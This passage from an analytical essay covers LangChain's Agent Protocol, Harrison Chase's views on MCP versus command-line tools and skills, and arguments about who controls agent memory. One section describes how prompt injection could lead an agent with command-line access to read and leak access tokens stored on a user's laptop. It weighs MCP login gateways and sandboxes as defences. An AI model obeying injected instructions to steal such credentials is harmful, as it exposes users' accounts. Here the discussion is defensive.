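Aegra, an open-source project begun in July 2025, is closer to what LangChain intended. Companies can run this server on their own machines instead of paying for LangChain's hosting, and it works with LangGraph Studio and LangChain's client library. Aegra is good evidence that the protocol makes it easier to leave LangChain's hosting, but weaker evidence of a standard across frameworks, since its selling point is compatibility with LangChain's software.

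I think Agent Protocol has become a useful interface for LangChain's products and some related software, but not the common language for agents that LangChain proposed. Its uptake has been far smaller than MCP's. One likely reason is that the team that builds an agent often also builds the application that calls it. That team writes the connection once and gains little from a standard, whereas the owner of a popular service wants its tools to work in many companies' agents.

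LangChain's position in the market may also discourage others from adopting the protocol. The company says its commercial platform implements everything in the protocol and more. A program that uses only the open protocol should therefore work with LangChain's Agent Server, but a program written for Agent Server may depend on features that other servers lack. For example, a background subagent on Agent Server can notify the main agent when it finishes, while on any other server the main agent has to keep checking.

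Even "superset" is not quite accurate. The open specification puts the new event stream at /threads/{thread_id}/stream, while LangChain's *Protocol v2 Command* documentation puts it at /threads/{thread_id}/stream/events. A program that follows the open specification would send its request to the wrong address on LangChain's server.

Agent Protocol is open in that anyone may implement it and the licence lets others copy and change the specification. It is also neutral between frameworks in that an agent doesn't have to use LangGraph, although one of the new streaming channels carries events from Pregel, LangGraph's internal engine. But LangChain controls what goes into the protocol. TechTarget's *Big vendors back Linux Foundation agentic workflows project* reports that Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 and that AGNTCY followed. A competitor has good reason to prefer a protocol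 that LangChain cannot change by itself, but LangChain chose Agent Protocol over A2A because it wanted the freedom to change its own protocol quickly.

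## Chase's later views on tools, memory and open standards

On 22 August 2025, five months after Chase's debate with Campos, Jay Hack published an interview with Chase on AI Hot Takes, his podcast about AI and coding. One chapter is titled "Why CLI tools might beat MCP for agent interactions". (A CLI, or command-line interface, lets a user control a program by typing commands.) The title doesn't show whether Chase or Hack made the argument, so it is not evidence that Chase had turned against MCP. Two weeks earlier, Hack's episode with Merrill Lutsky of the code review company Graphite had a chapter title about why MCP beats the command line for complex work.

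By 2026, Chase was calling MCP the standard, and he was much more worried about who controls an agent's memory.

### Commands and skills instead of tool definitions

An agent that can use a command line needs only one tool, which runs whatever command the model writes. To list the open bug reports in a GitHub project, for example, the model writes a command for GitHub's command-line program, and the agent's software runs it and returns the output to the model. The model can look up unfamiliar commands in the program's help text.

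This saves space in the model's context. In Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents*, Martin, an engineer who has worked on Deep Agents, says that GitHub's MCP server has about 35 tools, whose descriptions take up some 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Loading tools only when needed also saves space.

Skills save space in a similar way. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job. The model first receives only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task needs them. Chase told VentureBeat in March 2026 that this lets developers keep the system prompt small.

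A skill explains how to do a job, but the agent still needs a way to act, such as a command or an MCP tool. Sam Partee, a co-founder of Arcade, gave an example when he and Chase appeared on theCUBE in early 2026. He was writing a skill to help Deep Agents put an application on Amazon's cloud, while Arcade handled the connection to Amazon.

The best argument for MCP over commands is that it can keep passwords and similar credentials away from the model. Partee said that many people keep access tokens, which work like passwords, on their laptops. An agent that can run any command there can often read those tokens, so an attacker could steal them through prompt injection. With a remote MCP server, the client can log in and attach the token to each request, so the model handles only the tool, its arguments and the result. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Sean Lynch called this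 the real advantage of MCP over skills and command lines, and suggested that the ideal MCP might be just a login gateway.

This protects the token, but an attacker can still use prompt injection to misuse the tool. The command line usually exposes more, and Wilson (2026), in *MCP is Dead*, expects serious security consequences because models now tend to use it directly. On theCUBE, Chase proposed moving agents into sandboxes, which are isolated cloud environments, because people probably don't want an agent to access everything on their laptop.

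### What Chase said about MCP in 2026

Chase gave his clearest verdict on MCP in the same interview, while advising a beginner to learn about agents by using a coding agent. He said other agents tend to follow coding agents, and gave the example that "coding agents adopted MCP, MCP became the standard". This answers the question in his 2025 poll, though he did not say whether MCP was well designed.

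In January 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that LangChain had both an MCP server and a command-line program for LangSmith, its commercial service for recording and checking what agents do. He said it had the command-line program because coding agents are "actually great at using CLIs". A coding agent can use the program to download the record of a failed run, work out what went wrong and correct the code.

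LangChain used the command line when it built its own agent for this work, LangSmith Engine, which looks through the records of other agents for recurring errors and suggests fixes. Chase demonstrated Engine around mid-2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*. He said that when LangChain tried OpenAI's Codex on the same job, Codex performed very well by writing many small scripts to search the records, so LangChain changed Engine to work that way too. LangChain controls both Engine and LangSmith, so it had little need for a protocol between them. This fits what Chase said in 2025, when he saw no chance of using MCP in an agent he was writing for a particular task.

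On another point, Chase had moved closer to Campos, who had argued in 2025 that developers need to tailor an agent to its tools. Chase told Sequoia Capital that MCP, skills and subagents work well or badly depending on the prompts around them, which in some products run to hundreds of lines. He now described much of that tailoring as something the harness does. The harness is the software around a model that runs its loop and manages its tools, context and memory. A user who adds an MCP server to a good harness benefits from the work of the harness's makers, even if those makers have never heard of the server.

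### The argument about memory

According to its description, the August 2025 podcast explains why memory was not yet the bottleneck for agents. By January 2026 Chase thought memory could be a moat, an advantage that competitors find hard to copy. He made the full argument on 11 April 2026 in *Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026), which starts from the claim that a harness and an agent's memory are hard to separate.

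The harness decides what the model sees. During a conversation, it keeps the messages and the results of tool calls, and shortens them when they no longer fit in the model's context, which is called compaction. It also decides what to save for later conversations and when to bring it back. Chase cites Sarah Wooders, chief technology officer of the agent company Letta, who likened plugging memory into a harness to plugging driving into a car. He allows that separate memory systems may make sense one day, once developers agree on good ways to handle memory.

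From this he concludes that whoever controls the harness controls the memory. He describes three arrangements, from mildly bad to worst:

| Arrangement | Chase's example | What the customer loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider stores the conversation | OpenAI's Responses API | The ability to continue old conversations with another company's model |
| The harness is closed, so outsiders can't read its code | Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | Any memory files whose structure and use only the old harness's makers know |
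| The provider runs the whole harness and keeps the long-term memory | Claude Managed Agents | Possibly all of the memory |

Finally, Chase argues that developers have found it fairly easy to change models because the models kept nothing between requests. Once an agent has learned its users' habits, a replacement has to learn them again. He thinks this gives model companies a strong incentive to keep memory on their own servers. Chase (2026) repeated the point in a post on X on 2 May, writing that switching model providers is easy but switching harnesses is less so.

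His example is an email assistant he had used for months on Fleet, LangChain's platform for making agents without programming. Someone deleted it by accident. Chase made a new one from the same template, but it was much worse, and he had to teach it his preferences and tone again.

The story shows that memory is valuable, but the problem was lost data, and a backup would have solved it. An earlier story Chase told in January is better evidence for lock-in. He wanted to move an email agent into LangChain's Agent Builder. The new agent had the same starting prompt and tools but none of the memories, and it was so much worse that he still hadn't fully switched. In both cases, no model company was holding the agent's memories.

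But Chase also said in January that ChatGPT's memory had not made him more attached to the product, because he asks it about unrelated things and rarely repeats himself. His argument therefore applies best to agents that repeatedly do the same job for the same people.

### What AGENTS.md and skills standardize

Chase's remedy is an open harness, and he recommends LangChain's Deep Agents. It works with models from different companies, can save memories in several common databases, and can run on a customer's own servers. He also points out that it uses open standards such as AGENTS.md and skills.

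AGENTS.md is a plain text file of standing instructions for an agent. The standard mainly sets the file's name and where an agent should look for it, and the author can write anything in it. The skills format is slightly stricter: each skill has a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description, followed by instructions. A team can therefore keep both kinds of file when it changes harness, and a person can read and correct them.

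But the formats don't determine how a harness uses the files. One harness might keep all of AGENTS.md in context throughout a long task, while another might lose part of it in compaction. Harnesses also differ in how they present the list of skills and whether they let an agent rewrite its own instructions. Chase quotes questions like these from Wooders to show how closely memory depends on the harness, and they are an equally good reason not to rely on file formats to make memory portable.

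Much of an agent's memory may also be stored outside files like AGENTS.md. Suppose an email assistant learns that its user always declines meetings on Fridays. If it adds this to AGENTS.md, a new harness can read it, but if it saves the preference in a database, someone has to export it and convert it to a form the new harness can use. The store in LangChain's Agent Protocol gives programs a common way to fetch such items, but it doesn't define what they mean. Old conversations and their summaries raise the same problem.

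### LangChain's interest in the remedy

Chase has a commercial reason to recommend open harnesses, because a company that adopts Deep Agents is a likely customer for LangSmith, LangChain's product for recording and evaluating what agents do. He said on theCUBE that about half of LangChain works on its open-source frameworks and the other half on observability.

In *Thoughts on Agent Harness and Memory*, the software engineer Gaurav Ramesh argues that Deep Agents moves the lock-in from the model to the harness. Deep Agents is built on LangChain and LangGraph, which are open source but belong to the same company. A customer can change models easily, but the way the agent summarizes and remembers still depends on LangChain's software. The records of what the agent has done may also be in LangSmith. Ramesh accepts that customers are free to run and modify the software themselves, but expects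 that most won't or can't.

Something Chase said in January supports this. He predicted that most companies would use a harness from LangChain or somebody else instead of building their own, because a harness is harder to build than a framework. Most would therefore depend on a supplier under his plan too. But Deep Agents has the MIT licence, according to Talk Python, so customers may keep using and changing the code whatever LangChain does next. They can also read how it stores memories and write a program to convert them. Customers of a closed service can't do either unless the provider helps them. Ramesh's objection is a good reason to doubt that leaving LangChain would be easy, but Deep Agents is still less restrictive than Claude Managed Agents.

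*Harrison Chase Says You Don't Own Your Memory Without an Open Harness* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, raises a different objection. The blog's owner uses Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, alongside the open-source agent OpenClaw, and keeps the instructions, glossary and writing rules in text files that the owner controls. Moving to another harness would mostly mean copying the files, renaming one and correcting some paths. The post concludes that where memory is stored and in what format matters more than the harness's licence.

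That correction is sound, and an example in Chase's own essay supports it. Codex is open source, yet Chase complains that it produces encrypted conversation summaries that are useless outside OpenAI's systems. An open harness is not enough, then, to make memory portable. But gu-log's files hold mainly rules that somebody chose to write down, which are the easiest kind of memory to move. Chase's email assistant gained its knowledge gradually from corrections, and a user may not know where a closed harness stores such knowledge.

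Chase does not appear to have answered either critic directly. In his mid-2026 talk he still urged companies to own their model, context and harness, but he advised them to start with a ready-made harness, naming Codex and Claude Code as well as Deep Agents. This advice is less self-interested than his essay. However, a company that follows it with Claude Code may build up the kind of memory he warned about. Teams can limit this risk by keeping memory in their own files from the start, or by choosing a permanent harness before they add long-term memory, which Chase says the first version of an agent often lacks.

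### Whether this conflicts with his defence of MCP

In 2025 Chase defended MCP as a way to add tools to agents their users don't control, such as Cursor, whose users can't replace its harness. His 2026 essay told companies that build agents, and can choose what to build them on, to control the harness. The two positions are compatible because he was mostly addressing different people.

Chase writes in the essay that memory should belong to the agent's developer, who can use it to build a proprietary dataset. "Your memory" therefore means the developer's memory. A company that builds a travel assistant on Deep Agents can take what the assistant has learned to another model provider, but its customers can't necessarily take their preferences to another travel assistant.

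The positions are harder to reconcile for the subject experts Chase had in mind in 2025, who want to make agents without programming. On a platform like Fleet, they can choose the tools, but the platform runs the harness and keeps the memory. MCP lets them use the same tools elsewhere, but the more they teach the agent, the more memory they lose if they leave. An open licence does little to help them directly, because they don't program. They need the platform to export their agent's memory in a form that another harness can use.
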